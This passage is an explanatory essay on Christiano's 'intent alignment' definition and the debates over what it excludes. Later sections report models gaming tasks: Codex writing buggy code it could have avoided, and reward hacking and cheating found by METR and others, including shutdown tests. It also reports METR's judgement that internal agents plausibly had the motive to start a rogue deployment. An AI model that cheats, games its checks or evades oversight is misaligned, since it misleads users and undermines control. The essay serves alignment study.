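# Intent alignment: why its definition leaves out competence, moral correctness, misuse and coordination

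## What intent alignment means and where the term came from

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator, the person or group it works for, wants it to do, whether or not it succeeds. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published this definition in April 2018 under the name "alignment", and the name "intent alignment" came later. Other researchers use "AI alignment" much more broadly, to mean making advanced AI produce good outcomes, and the two usages have conflicted ever since.

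Christiano's definition of intent alignment leaves out competence, moral correctness, misuse and coordination. An aligned AI can still be ignorant or clumsy. Its operator's wishes can be morally mistaken, or the operator can mean harm. Many AIs, each aligned with its own operator, can still end up in a conflict that none of the operators wanted. Christiano explicitly excluded competence and moral correctness in 2018. The exclusion of misuse and coordination follows from how he framed the problem.

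### The definition and the assistant

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The alignment problem is then how to build powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators. Working out the right thing to do is a separate problem. An aligned AI would try to work that out but, like a person, might fail.

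To explain the idea, Christiano asks the reader to picture a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. Christiano calls this assistant aligned, and would count the alignment problem as solved if someone built an AI with an analogous relationship to H. The assistant is still far from perfect. The post lists four kinds of error that remain open to them:

- They may misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what H wants at a particular moment.
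- They may know too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect.
- They may know too little about H's preferences to realise that H would mind a side effect.
- They may set out to build an aligned AI and end up with an unaligned one.

Suppose H asks the assistant to get the dining room ready for guests. The assistant might set out dinner plates when H meant tea, polish the table with a fluid that strips the varnish, or throw out a chipped mug without knowing that H treasured it. These mistakes don't make the assistant misaligned, because in each case they were trying to do what H wanted.

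The last error on the list is far more serious than a ruined table. If an aligned but careless AI builds a powerful successor that is not aligned, the result could be as bad as if the first system had been hostile. So an AI can be aligned under this definition and still be unsafe. Christiano treats motive as separate from knowledge and ability. An assistant who learned everything about H would make fewer mistakes and be a better assistant, but in Christiano's usage they would be no more aligned than before.

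He extends the same treatment to "moral or psychological errors". Correcting them is no part of alignment, except where the correction helps to get the AI to try in the first place. Christiano concedes that a broader definition would be defensible and gives two reasons for preferring his own: he thought many of the extra problems much less urgent, and he expected them to call for different techniques. (The claim about urgency drew the sharpest objections, and he later regretted putting it into an argument about definitions.)

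In the post, Christiano means "what H wants" *de dicto*, so an AI that buys apples for H, who prefers oranges, is still aligned if it bought them because it was trying to do what H wants. An aligned AI also tries to follow H's wishes about when to ask questions. Before buying the fruit, it should weigh how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. It can get this wrong too, for instance by staying quiet when H would have welcomed an interruption.

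Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he thinks "what H wants" is the harder phrase of the two. He considers clarifying that phrase part of the alignment problem, because nobody can build an AI that tries to do what H wants without some account of what wanting is. The exclusion of moral correctness therefore covers only whether H's wishes are good, not what it means for H to wish something. The definition may also not apply to very limited assistants. If an assistant cannot recognise H or communicate with H, Christiano doubts that it is meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned.

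### The principal–agent problem

The human assistant is an example of what economists have long studied as the principal–agent problem, which arises when one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has interests of its own. For example, a person selling a house wants the best price, but the estate agent, who earns a small percentage of that price, may prefer to sell quickly rather than wait for a slightly better offer. The seller cannot easily tell how hard the estate agent is working, so the seller looks for a contract that aligns their interests.

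*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes economists and alignment researchers as facing the same question of how to get agents to try to do what we want. The word "try" makes this a question about motivation. A loyal but clumsy employee costs an employer money, but better incentives will not help, because the employee already wants what the employer wants. A definition of alignment modelled on the conflict of interest between employer and employee therefore leaves out competence.

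The comparison is imperfect because an employer mostly takes the employee's wants as they are and adjusts pay and supervision, whereas an AI's developer helps form whatever wants the system has. People also disagree about what the economics implies. Economists call the principal's losses from a failure "agency rents". The economist Robin Hanson argues that Christiano's picture of an AI catastrophe is essentially an agency problem with extremely high rents, and that research on principals and agents is strong evidence against rents of that size.

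Christiano's account of the danger depends more on how many AI workers there are than on how bad any one of them is. In an interview with Filan (2021) on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said that the metaphor of a bad employee was "not that bad", but that one should imagine a society with ten bad employees for every human being. The AI systems would do almost all the work, including that of the armed forces. People who noticed that things were going badly might have nobody else to delegate to, and the systems could by then be strong enough to prevent a change. His forecast helps explain why a definition based on what a system is trying to do seemed useful. He is concerned with capable systems trying to do something other than what people want, and making those systems more capable would make the problem worse.

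### From "control" to "alignment"

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used the principal–agent comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on what he called the control problem. *Superintelligence 13*, a summary written for an online reading group, describes the two problems he distinguishes. The "first principal-agent problem" is the familiar one between people, such as a sponsor who wants an employee to carry out the sponsor's wishes. The "second principal-agent problem" is between a developer and an AI.

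Bostrom argues that developers cannot solve the second problem just by watching how the AI behaves, and he proposes two kinds of remedy. Capability control limits what the AI can do. Developers might box it in by limiting its contact with the outside world, stunt it by withholding information, or set tripwires that shut it down if it crosses a set limit. Motivation selection shapes the AI's goals.

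According to people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested the word "alignment" to them in 2014. MIRI had been using "Friendly AI" and wanted a more sober name, and neither Russell nor MIRI liked "the control problem". Russell and MIRI only gradually realized that they had understood "Friendly AI" differently, and the difference carried over into how each used "alignment".

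Christiano was still using the word "control" in February 2016, when the entry *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* listed his writing under that title. That November, *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (Christiano, 2016) ordered the three terms from broadest to narrowest. Safety covered the risks from AI in general. Control was the problem of getting AI systems to attempt the right thing, so that they do not competently pursue the wrong one. Value alignment was the problem of building systems that share human preferences, including the work of clarifying what those preferences are. His current meaning of "alignment" is therefore close to his earlier meaning of "control", and readers who apply the newer vocabulary to the older posts will misread them. His earlier use of "alignment" also included some of the work on human values that he now treats as separate.

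Christiano had already separated coordination from AI control by then, before he renamed either problem. Five days earlier, in *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) had argued that solving AI control only delays the moment when the world must learn to coordinate, though he thought the delay well worth having.

The name changed in 2017. MIRI was by then already using the idea of an operator, and its executive director, Soares (2017), described a talk at Google as being about aligning smarter-than-human AI "with operators' goals". In an email thread that included many people from MIRI, Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to Christiano's use of "control" and proposed "AI alignment" for what Bostrom had called the second principal–agent problem. Christiano adopted the term. He has since said that he probably misunderstood what Bensinger intended, but he reasoned at the time that if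 the agent is trying to do what the principal wants, the principal–agent problem looks solved.

This origin helps explain why the definition leaves out problems among people. Bostrom described two agency problems, one among people and one between a developer and an AI, and Christiano used the new word only for the second. His definition mentions one AI, A, and one human, H, so it doesn't cover a sponsor whose developers ignore instructions or rival companies that cannot agree to slow down.

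The new name also covered less than the old one, which people now tend to forget. In a postscript to the 2018 post, Christiano explains that the control problem is about coping with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's, while alignment is the narrower approach of avoiding any difference. Locking the AI in a secure box therefore counts as control but not as alignment. Further discussion with people at MIRI after the post came out led to a loose compromise that included boxing in alignment again, and Christiano said that he should have updated the text before it was republished later that year. He never did, and people cite the narrower version. "Control" has meanwhile become a separate term, which CeSIA, a French research centre, uses in its AI safety textbook for the means of restraining a system that acts against human interests.

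By October 2019, Christiano had begun to add the qualifier "intent". In *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano (2019) introduced a talk about how "intent alignment" fits into the larger task of making AI go well. The qualifier was useful because he had not always used "alignment" in the narrow sense. *AI alignment topics*, his undated note about research funding, defines "AI alignment" as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests", a definition that doesn't mention an operator. In 2018 he had said that he had no strong view on which problem should be called "alignment", as long as some term separated the narrow problem from understanding what humans want or solving philosophy.

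### The broad definition on Arbital

The main rival definition of "AI alignment" is older, and comes from a March 2015 entry on Arbital, an online reference work that carried much of MIRI's thinking. In *AI alignment*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) uses the term for the whole field of research into building advanced AI systems so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He treats both "advanced" and "good" as placeholders for ideas still under debate. He compares alignment to pointing a rocket in a particular direction once it is built. He disliked the term "control problem" because it suggested a rocket already aimed the wrong way, with people wrestling to turn it.

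The rocket metaphor fits Christiano's definition about as well as it fits Yudkowsky's, and Christiano has used this in his own defence, arguing that most of MIRI's work was about pointing an AI in some direction. The rest of the entry is harder to reconcile with his narrower definition. It even counts estimating how fast an AI would gain capability after crossing some threshold as alignment theory. Another part of Arbital reserved the phrase "totally aligned" for an agent that can assess the exact value of well-described outcomes. Under Christiano's definition, an AI could fall far short of the knowledge this requires and still be perfectly aligned.

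Yudkowsky also rejects the kind of division that Christiano was about to make. He argues that building an advanced AI and causing it to produce good outcomes are not separate problems, just as engineers do not have one theory for building bridges and another theory of "bridge safety" for stopping them from falling down. When the computer engineer Wei Dai argued for the Arbital usage, Christiano asked whether it included making an AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions lead to better outcomes. If it did, he said, the definition did not distinguish alignment from capability and was useless to him. Dai accepted that it included improving at least those predictions where an error could be catastrophic. He suggested keeping "alignment" for the broad set of problems and calling Christiano's part of it "motivation".

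Dai had the better case about which usage came first, and Christiano later agreed that the Arbital usage came before his own. That does not settle which definition is more useful. The bridge comparison is a good argument for not leaving safety until the end, but a weaker one against giving the parts of the job separate names, since bridge engineers distinguish a bad design from bad steel.

### The 2019 diagram

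The main slide of the talk that Christiano introduced in October 2019 shows where he thought the excluded problems belong. The goal of making AI go well is at the top, with three branches below it: making AI competent, making AI aligned, and coping with the impacts of AI. Intent alignment is the middle branch, and nothing on the slide suggests that it would be enough by itself.

The slide goes into most detail on the alignment branch because Christiano worked on it. It first separates paying the "alignment tax" (whatever extra cost or loss of performance an aligned AI carries compared with an unaligned one) from reducing that tax through technical work. It then divides the technical work by whether the algorithm learns, plans or deduces, and Christiano marks the alignment of systems that learn as his own concern. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), the published version of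 the talk, then distinguishes outer alignment, designing objectives that reward aligned behaviour, from inner alignment, making sure that the trained system really pursues the objective. Christiano keeps the competence and alignment branches apart because he expects the alignment problem to persist even as AI grows more competent.

Rohin Shah, then a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, broadly agreed with the slide in his weekly digest of the field (Shah (2019), in *[AN #74]: Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*). He hoped that an AI with the right motives would check with people before taking unusual and irreversible actions, which would make the robustness of its abilities less important. He noticed that the slide shows the tax only under alignment, and guessed that coping with impacts would also require extra work, though perhaps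 not technical work. He was unsure how well the upper branches would fit quite different dangerous systems, such as very powerful deductive algorithms.

In Shah's reading, some policy work helps developers pay the tax, and some helps society handle the impacts. His example was GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI at first held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to develop detectors for machine-written text, which Shah counted as paying the tax. It also gave them practice in agreeing when not to release a model, which he counted as handling impacts. This sorting is debatable, because a detector looks at least as much like a way to handle a model's impacts as a way to pay the tax. The boundary between the two branches is probably less clear than the slide makes it look.

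Coping with impacts is the broadest of the three branches, and Christiano gave examples of what it covers when Filan asked him in the interview about dangers from AI other than misalignment. Neither example requires an AI that is working against its operator. One was wars and failures of coordination in a world that AI has sped up enormously, so that a nuclear war that might have been centuries away happens within a few years. The other, which frightened him most, was that if machines do much of the thinking, humanity might settle on values it would not have endorsed beforehand, and nobody outside the process would be there to notice the mistake.

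Misuse isn't mentioned in the 2018 post, and no clause excludes it. H can be anybody, so an AI that tries hard to help a poisoner is aligned with the poisoner. On the 2019 slide, the resulting harm fits best under the impacts that society has to cope with.

| Left out of intent alignment | Text in which the exclusion appears | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and ability | Christiano's 2018 post; Christiano's 2019 diagram | Stated in 2018: alignment concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Competence has its own branch in 2019. |
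| Moral correctness | Christiano's 2018 post | Stated: an aligned AI can make moral errors, and finding out what is right is a separate problem. |
| Misuse | Christiano's 2018 post; Christiano's 2019 diagram | Implied: alignment is relative to an operator, whoever that is. The harm fits under coping with impacts. |
| Coordination | Christiano's 2019 diagram; earlier, Christiano's post on destructive technology | Implied in 2018 by the single operator. It fits under coping with impacts in 2019, and Christiano had already set it apart from AI control in 2016. |

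## What counts as trying, and how to tell it from inability

Christiano's definition depends on the word "trying", and he admits that it is unclear what the word means for a machine. People are practiced at telling a well-meaning bungler from someone who doesn't care, but they rely on knowing how human minds work, and they know much less about how an AI works. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to assume that an AI is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded. For example, evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but people do not try to have as many descendants as possible.

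An AI can make mistakes and still meet the definition of intent alignment. If nobody can tell an AI that tries and fails from one that isn't trying, then any failure can be explained as an honest mistake, and calling an AI "aligned" doesn't rule out any behavior.

### The de dicto and de re readings

The phrase "A is trying to do what H wants" has two readings, which philosophers call *de dicto* ("about what is said") and *de re* ("about the thing"). On the de dicto reading, A's goal is to do whatever H wants, and A has some belief about what that is. On the de re reading, A is trying to bring about the particular thing that H in fact wants, whether or not A thinks of it as something H wants.

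Suppose a shopper buys apples for H, not knowing that H prefers oranges. Christiano intends "trying to do what H wants" to be read de dicto, and the shopper is aligned only on that reading, because they are trying to get whatever H wants. On the de re reading, the shopper is not trying to do what H wants, because H wants oranges and the shopper isn't trying to get any.

The opposite case helps show why he might prefer the de dicto reading. Imagine a machine built to stockpile oranges. As long as H wants oranges, the machine is trying to do what H wants de re, but H plays no part in its aim, so it will keep buying oranges after H develops an allergy. The mistaken shopper would switch fruit as soon as H corrected the mistake. The de dicto reading allows for more errors, but it also picks out the assistant that most people would prefer.

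Wei Dai, who had argued with Christiano over the word "alignment" itself, found this reading unintuitive and said that he had to keep reminding himself of it when reading Christiano's work. MIRI had described an aligned system as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and Dai pointed out that most people would call an AI more reliable if it worked out that H likes oranges. Earlier in the same exchange, Christiano had argued that nobody could sensibly require an AI to pursue no harmful subgoals at all, since that would take perfect knowledge of the world. Both points seem right. An AI that knows H better is more useful, and no AI will know everything, so a definition that demanded correct beliefs would need some standard for how many errors to allow. (Christiano also means "wants" in an idealized sense, which is a matter for the exclusion of moral correctness.)

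### An overlooked harm, a secret plot and an unsafe question

Dai tested the definition on an AI that commits "mindcrime", a wrong done to minds that exist only inside a computation. For instance, an AI might predict people's behavior by simulating them in so much detail that the simulated people can suffer. Suppose the operator would be horrified by this, but the AI doesn't realize that it matters morally and so never asks. Dai first thought that such an AI is trying to do something he doesn't want. Christiano disagreed, arguing that the AI is aligned because it is trying to do what its operator wants, though it has made a moral error, as a human might.

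Christiano's contrasting example is an AI that plots to kill everyone but is too weak to take over. That AI is not aligned. It keeps the plan secret because it knows that its operator doesn't want everyone dead.

These verdicts differ because of how each AI's actions relate to what it believes about its operator. The simulating AI acts on an incomplete picture of what its operator cares about, while the plotting AI has an accurate picture and acts against it. The amount of harm does not explain the difference. Christiano accepts that an AI could, in principle, kill everyone by mistake, even in secret, while trying to do what its operator wants, and he thinks any sensible definition will have this consequence. Secrecy is good evidence that an AI is plotting, but not proof, since an assistant planning a surprise party is secretive too.

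Many cases lie in between. Dai described an AI that infers what its user wants with a hand-written procedure, which usually works but misses the user's objection to mindcrime. By Christiano's reasoning, this AI should count as aligned too. But if the procedure gets gradually worse, eventually nobody would say the AI is trying to do what the user wants, and Dai could not see where that change happens. He suggested a formal measure instead, the share of all physically achievable value that the AI would realize if it had unlimited computing power.

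Christiano did not think this would help. With unlimited computing power, an AI would no longer have a poor model of its user, so the measure would miss the errors Dai was worried about and would not show how the AI behaves on real hardware. He said he would gladly adopt a better formal definition if someone had one, but expected it to be easier to find after more progress on the problem itself. That left Dai's question about the boundary unanswered.

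In another of Dai's cases, someone builds a perfect imitation of a human who wants to help H. To make it more capable, they connect it to an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. The imitation isn't careful enough and asks an unsafe question, which sets off harmful optimization inside the oracle, and the oracle destroys the world. Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation, of competence or of both.

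Rohin Shah at first thought this was clearly a failure of competence, because the human imitation presumably did not want the world destroyed and did not foresee that its question would destroy it. Dai replied that once the oracle begins to optimize for something harmful, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what H wants. Shah answered that he had been thinking only about the imitation. He doubted that the combined system had a single motivation, and said that for that reason he would call it a failure of motivation if he had to choose.

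This answer was awkward because Christiano's own research proposals involve systems made of many cooperating parts, and Dai asked whether the concept applied to those. Christiano said it applies to a system of many agents as well as to one. In his view, the oracle is not aligned when someone asks it a question that sets off harmful optimization, and the imitation and oracle together are not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question. Shah later said he roughly agreed. One can say that the combined system is not intent-aligned even if there is no single thing it is trying to do.

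Dai noticed a drawback in Christiano's answer, which is that it makes alignment a property of a system in a particular situation. The same system can be aligned when it faces one question and unaligned when it faces another. Calling an AI aligned without qualification would therefore require knowing something about the situations it will face. Dai suggested that this might mean being able to keep the AI out of situations in which its alignment fails.

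The case also shows how ignorance in one part of a system can make the whole system misaligned. A list of safe questions would make the imitation more competent and also keep the combined system aligned. Whether the system counts as aligned also depends on where one draws its boundary. Christiano's 2018 post allows that an aligned assistant might build an unaligned AI by mistake. If the imitation had built the oracle and released it, instead of being connected to it from the beginning, the same carelessness would count as an honest mistake by an aligned AI.

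### Kosoy's objection

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, argued that intent alignment is too ill-defined to be of much use. One of her examples is inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour and then pursues those goals itself. The system must assume something about how people's behaviour relates to their goals, and that assumption may be bad. If it assumes that people always act in their own best interests, it will conclude that a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants to smoke. With worse assumptions, it might infer goals that have nothing to do with the person.

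One can describe such a system either as trying to do what the user wants but being wrong about what that is, or as optimizing something unrelated to what the user wants. Kosoy asked where the line between the two falls.

An argument that she had made earlier in the exchange puts the problem more sharply. A designer could give an AI's model of the world a symbol for "true reward", stipulate that the symbol means whatever the user truly wants, and have the AI maximize the amount of true reward it expects. By construction, this AI is trying to do what the user wants, and anything bad that it does is an innocent mistake. But unless the designer also builds in assumptions that connect the symbol to evidence about the user, the AI could do anything at all. If it happened to believe that paving over the oceans produces the most true reward, it would pave over the oceans and still be aligned. Kosoy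 concluded that intent alignment depends on how we interpret an algorithm, not only on the algorithm itself, and that where it is well defined it is a very weak condition. (She also argued that an honest error could be catastrophic, which is an objection to leaving out competence.)

Shah replied that the inverse reinforcement learning system, as Kosoy described it, is not intent-aligned, although he acknowledged that the case is fuzzy. He thought it was even clearer that the system is not corrigible, meaning roughly that it would not help people correct it. He agreed that the judgment depends on how one interprets what the algorithm is doing. But he thought the judgment would usually be fairly clear to someone who had all the information about the situation, and that an interpretation can still be good evidence about whether a system is safe.

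Shah didn't explain why the system fails, but his earlier remark in the exchange suggests a reason. He noted that whether an AI is trying to help cannot depend only on what it does in one situation, and might depend on what it would do in others. Suppose the smoker tells the AI, "I want to quit, so stop buying me cigarettes." An AI that is aiming at whatever the smoker wants will treat this as strong evidence that it was wrong. An AI that cannot give up its assumption will find some way to explain the request as coming from a contented smoker, and will keep buying cigarettes. It makes little sense to say that the second AI is trying to do what the smoker wants, whatever its designer called the quantity it maximizes.

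This suggests an experiment in which we vary the situation and see whether the AI's behaviour changes as it would if the AI were trying to help. It does not give a sharp line, because systems can respond to correction more or less well, and Kosoy is right that the concept falls short of a mathematical definition.

### The Codex test

Researchers at OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind on Codex, an early language model trained to write computer code. In an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), they start from Christiano's definition but acknowledge that it is unclear how far such a model has intentions. Codex learned to predict how code continues, so they thought it more natural to describe it as "trying" to continue the text in front of it than as "trying" to be helpful. They therefore looked for conditions they could check without settling what the model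 intends.

Their test looks for cases in which a model gives the user B although the user would rather have had A. Such a case counts as intent misalignment if both of the following are true:

- The model is capable of outputting A.
- The model is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

"Capable" here includes abilities that the model does not normally show. A model is capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, or by training it further on far less data than it originally learned from. It is also capable of a task if it can do another task that requires the first one. These criteria are meant to count methods that bring out an ability the model already has and exclude methods that add a new one.

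One prompt, for example, begins with a function that is supposed to list the planets between two given planets. It returns everything in the list after the first planet named and before the second. This works for Jupiter and Neptune, but for Earth and Mercury the code runs without an error and returns nothing instead of Venus, because Earth comes after Mercury in the list. Two more flawed solutions follow, and then the task that Codex has to complete, which is to find the smallest number of elements in an array that must change for the array to read the same in both directions. For the array 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 7, 9, 6 the right answer is 4, because none of the four mirrored pairs match.

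Suppose Codex writes a loop that stops one pair too early and returns 3, when the user wanted one that returns 4. If Codex usually writes the correct version when the examples above the task are also correct, it has the ability. If it can also tell a user who wants working code from one who wants more code in the same flawed style, the bug counts as misalignment. But if Codex writes the faulty loop no matter what comes before it, and a little extra training makes no difference, it can't do the task.

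The experiment used 158 programming problems with automatic tests. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug. They had Codex models of various sizes attempt all 158 problems after seeing three correct solutions, three buggy ones, or none. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling the models to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped a little but did not close the gap.

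The most informative result is that the gap grows with model size. If the extra bugs came from a lack of skill, we would expect larger models to add fewer of them. Larger models are presumably better at noticing that the code so far is buggy, and so they continue it with bugs to match. In this case, greater ability made the model fall further short of the help it could have given.

The researchers measured whether Codex could write better code, but they only assumed that it could tell what the user wanted, because someone could easily train it to detect the instruction. They also considered whether the buggy examples were so unlike anything in the training data that Codex could not write good code after them. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because the public code that Codex learned from is full of similar mistakes.

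The notion of capability is also rather elastic. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in the main benchmark with one attempt each and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each. It is not obvious whether a model that gets a problem right once in 100 attempts is capable of solving it. (These scores are now of historical interest only, but the same question arises for any model that succeeds some of the time.)

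More seriously, the test would count some honest mistakes as misalignment. Suppose H told the assistant last week that he prefers oranges, and the assistant forgot and bought apples. The assistant could have bought oranges, and would have remembered the conversation if someone had mentioned it. This assistant is misaligned under the Codex test but aligned, though forgetful, under Christiano's definition. The test detects that a system failed to use what it knew, but that can happen without the system being indifferent to its operator.

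A model that passes the test may still be misaligned, because the conditions are sufficient for misalignment but not necessary, and because the model might have abilities that nobody has found a way to bring out. The researchers thought that tools for looking inside models would be needed where behaviour alone is inconclusive.

When Shah praised the experiment in his newsletter, another researcher objected that a system like Codex was doing what it was trained to do, which was to produce the most probable continuation. On that view, the buggy code is intended behaviour, and it is misleading to talk about motivation. Shah answered that he didn't care what the model was trained for, only whether it solved his problem. He sees the goal of alignment as a model that is motivated to help, so a model with no motivation doesn't meet it. The objector came to agree that "misalignment" was the right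 word.

Their exchange shows that, under Christiano's definition, an AI can fail to be aligned without pursuing some other goal of its own. Codex wasn't trying to help or to do harm, so we can't infer much about how dangerous it was from the finding that it was misaligned.

### Models that cheat although they know better

The OpenAI researchers had to assume that Codex could tell what its user wanted. This assumption is less necessary with later models, because researchers can ask them what the user wants. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, found that recent models cheated on tasks even though they could say that the user would object. Researchers call such cheating "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reward hacking became increasingly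 evident in METR's tests during early and mid-2025.

The rates of cheating that MIRI reports under different prompts count against the defence that a model cheats because it misunderstood the task. If the model had thought that any way of raising its score was fair, telling it what the user wants should have helped. But it cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt, and 95% of the time when the prompt also asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The added request may not have caused the increase, but it plainly did not stop the cheating.

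This is stronger evidence than the Codex experiment provided, because the claim that the model knows what the user wants no longer rests on a guess about further training. The added request also removes most of the worry that the model was just absent-minded, since an assistant holding a note that says "oranges" has much less excuse for forgetting them. The finding still doesn't show that the model cheated in full awareness, because it might be able to describe a rule without applying it to what it is doing at that moment, as people sometimes do.

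Even when a task is too hard to solve honestly, inability usually doesn't explain cheating, because the user would still prefer an honest attempt or an admission of failure to a fake solution. Admitting failure takes very little skill, so almost any capable language model meets the condition that it could have done what the user preferred.

A separate set of tests, *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, gave similar results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It adapted one scenario from METR's tasks and two from work by Palisade, another group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models. The Palisade scenarios were a chess game and a test of how models respond to being shut down. A fourth scenario was a more realistic version of the shutdown test. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to, followed by o1-preview. Anthropic's Claude Opus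 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ranking should be treated with caution because a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also served as the judge.

The models in these tests were also quite sensitive to changes in the prompt. If rewording the prompt gets a model to behave honestly, the model was able to do so, and its cheating more clearly counts as misalignment under the Codex test. But the same sensitivity makes it harder to believe that the model cheats in pursuit of a settled aim. We can therefore have good evidence that a model wasn't trying to do what the user wanted without having good evidence of what it was trying to do instead.

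Evaluators have nonetheless begun to judge models' motives. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Shah guessed that the deep-learning systems of the time were probably all too weak for anyone to speak coherently of their motivation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June of that year, assesses the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge. This conclusion treats ability and motive as separate requirements, much as Christiano did. It would be less alarming if either were missing. A model with the ability but no motive to use it, for example, would be a much smaller problem. The two also call for different remedies, and a company can respond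 to a dangerous ability with tighter monitoring.

### Consistent and inconsistent error

Another approach is to look at the pattern of a model's failures rather than at what it knows. If a model is pursuing the wrong goal, its errors should keep going in the same direction, rather than in all directions as they would if it were merely unreliable. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to ask whether capable AIs are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

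They borrowed a standard piece of statistics. If a model attempts the same task many times, its average error splits into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent component.

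For example, suppose two models write code that must pass four tests, and every attempt fails exactly one. Both models have an error of 0.25. The first model always fails the fourth test. Its attempts never differ, so the variance is 0, the squared bias is 0.25 and the incoherence is 0. The second model fails a different test each time, at random. It passes each test 75% of the time on average, 0.25 short of a perfect score, so its squared bias is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and its incoherence is 0.1875 ÷ 0.25, or 75%. The models have the same score, but the first seems to have a particular problem with the fourth test, while the second seems careless.

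Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, generally giving each model at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs, and questions about how an AI would behave in safety-relevant situations. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

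Difficulty doesn't fully explain this result, although hard questions could take longer and produce more scattered mistakes. The researchers divided the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less, and did the same with the number of actions in the programming tasks. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

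Greater capability did not reliably fix the problem. In the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Averaging the answers from several attempts helped, reducing the variance in proportion to the number of attempts but leaving the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world often cannot do this, because it cannot undo its first attempt.

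From these results, the researchers expect that capable AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely. In one of their transcripts, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. Such varied answers make it hard to attribute a fixed desire to survive to the model.

The method can't reliably separate motive from ability, though. The paper associates bias with misalignment, but consistent errors often come from ignorance. A student who learned the wrong date for a battle will give the same wrong date in every exam, without having a misaligned goal. The mistaken shopper will likewise buy apples every week until H speaks up. Inconsistent errors can come from a lack of effort. A contractor who doesn't care about the job may botch something different each day.

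The results are more useful as evidence about whether an AI is carrying out a dangerous plan, such as seizing power. Such a plan requires many steps towards the same end, so an AI whose failures are scattered is unlikely to be carrying one out. But scattered failures don't show that the AI is intent-aligned, because an AI may fail to try without trying to do anything else, as with Codex. The models also date from 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

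One of the paper's experiments comes closer to comparing motive with ability, because the researchers chose the goal themselves. They trained small models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. In this toy setting, then, the larger models' remaining errors were mostly failures of competence. But the training examples all demonstrated the correct goal, so the models had little chance to learn a wrong one.

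Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what its designers intended. They believe that their tasks involved no meaningful error of the second kind. But they worry that this error will come to dominate where the training objective is badly specified, because a more capable model has less variance and follows the objective more closely.

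MIRI describes an episode at OpenAI that shows how such an error can arise. A reward model, the part of the training process that scores a model's outputs, gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models in training learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of those outputs to train new models, and the habit grew until several models mentioned creatures constantly. Nobody wanted this, and the models could have written about other things. Goblins are harmless, but training can reward cheating in the same way. If a scoring program cannot distinguish a fake solution from a real one, it will reward both, and a more capable model will be better at finding fake solutions.

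## Other narrow definitions of alignment and what each leaves out

Christiano's definition is one of several that treat alignment as a narrow technical problem, and some of the others avoid the troublesome word "trying". The definitions look alike, but an AI that does harm through ignorance, or one that helps a criminal, is aligned under some of them and misaligned under others.

### Behaviour instead of motive

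In November 2018, seven months after Christiano's post, a group of researchers mostly at DeepMind proposed a definition based on behaviour. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". They proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback until it captures what the user intends, and then training an agent to maximise that reward.

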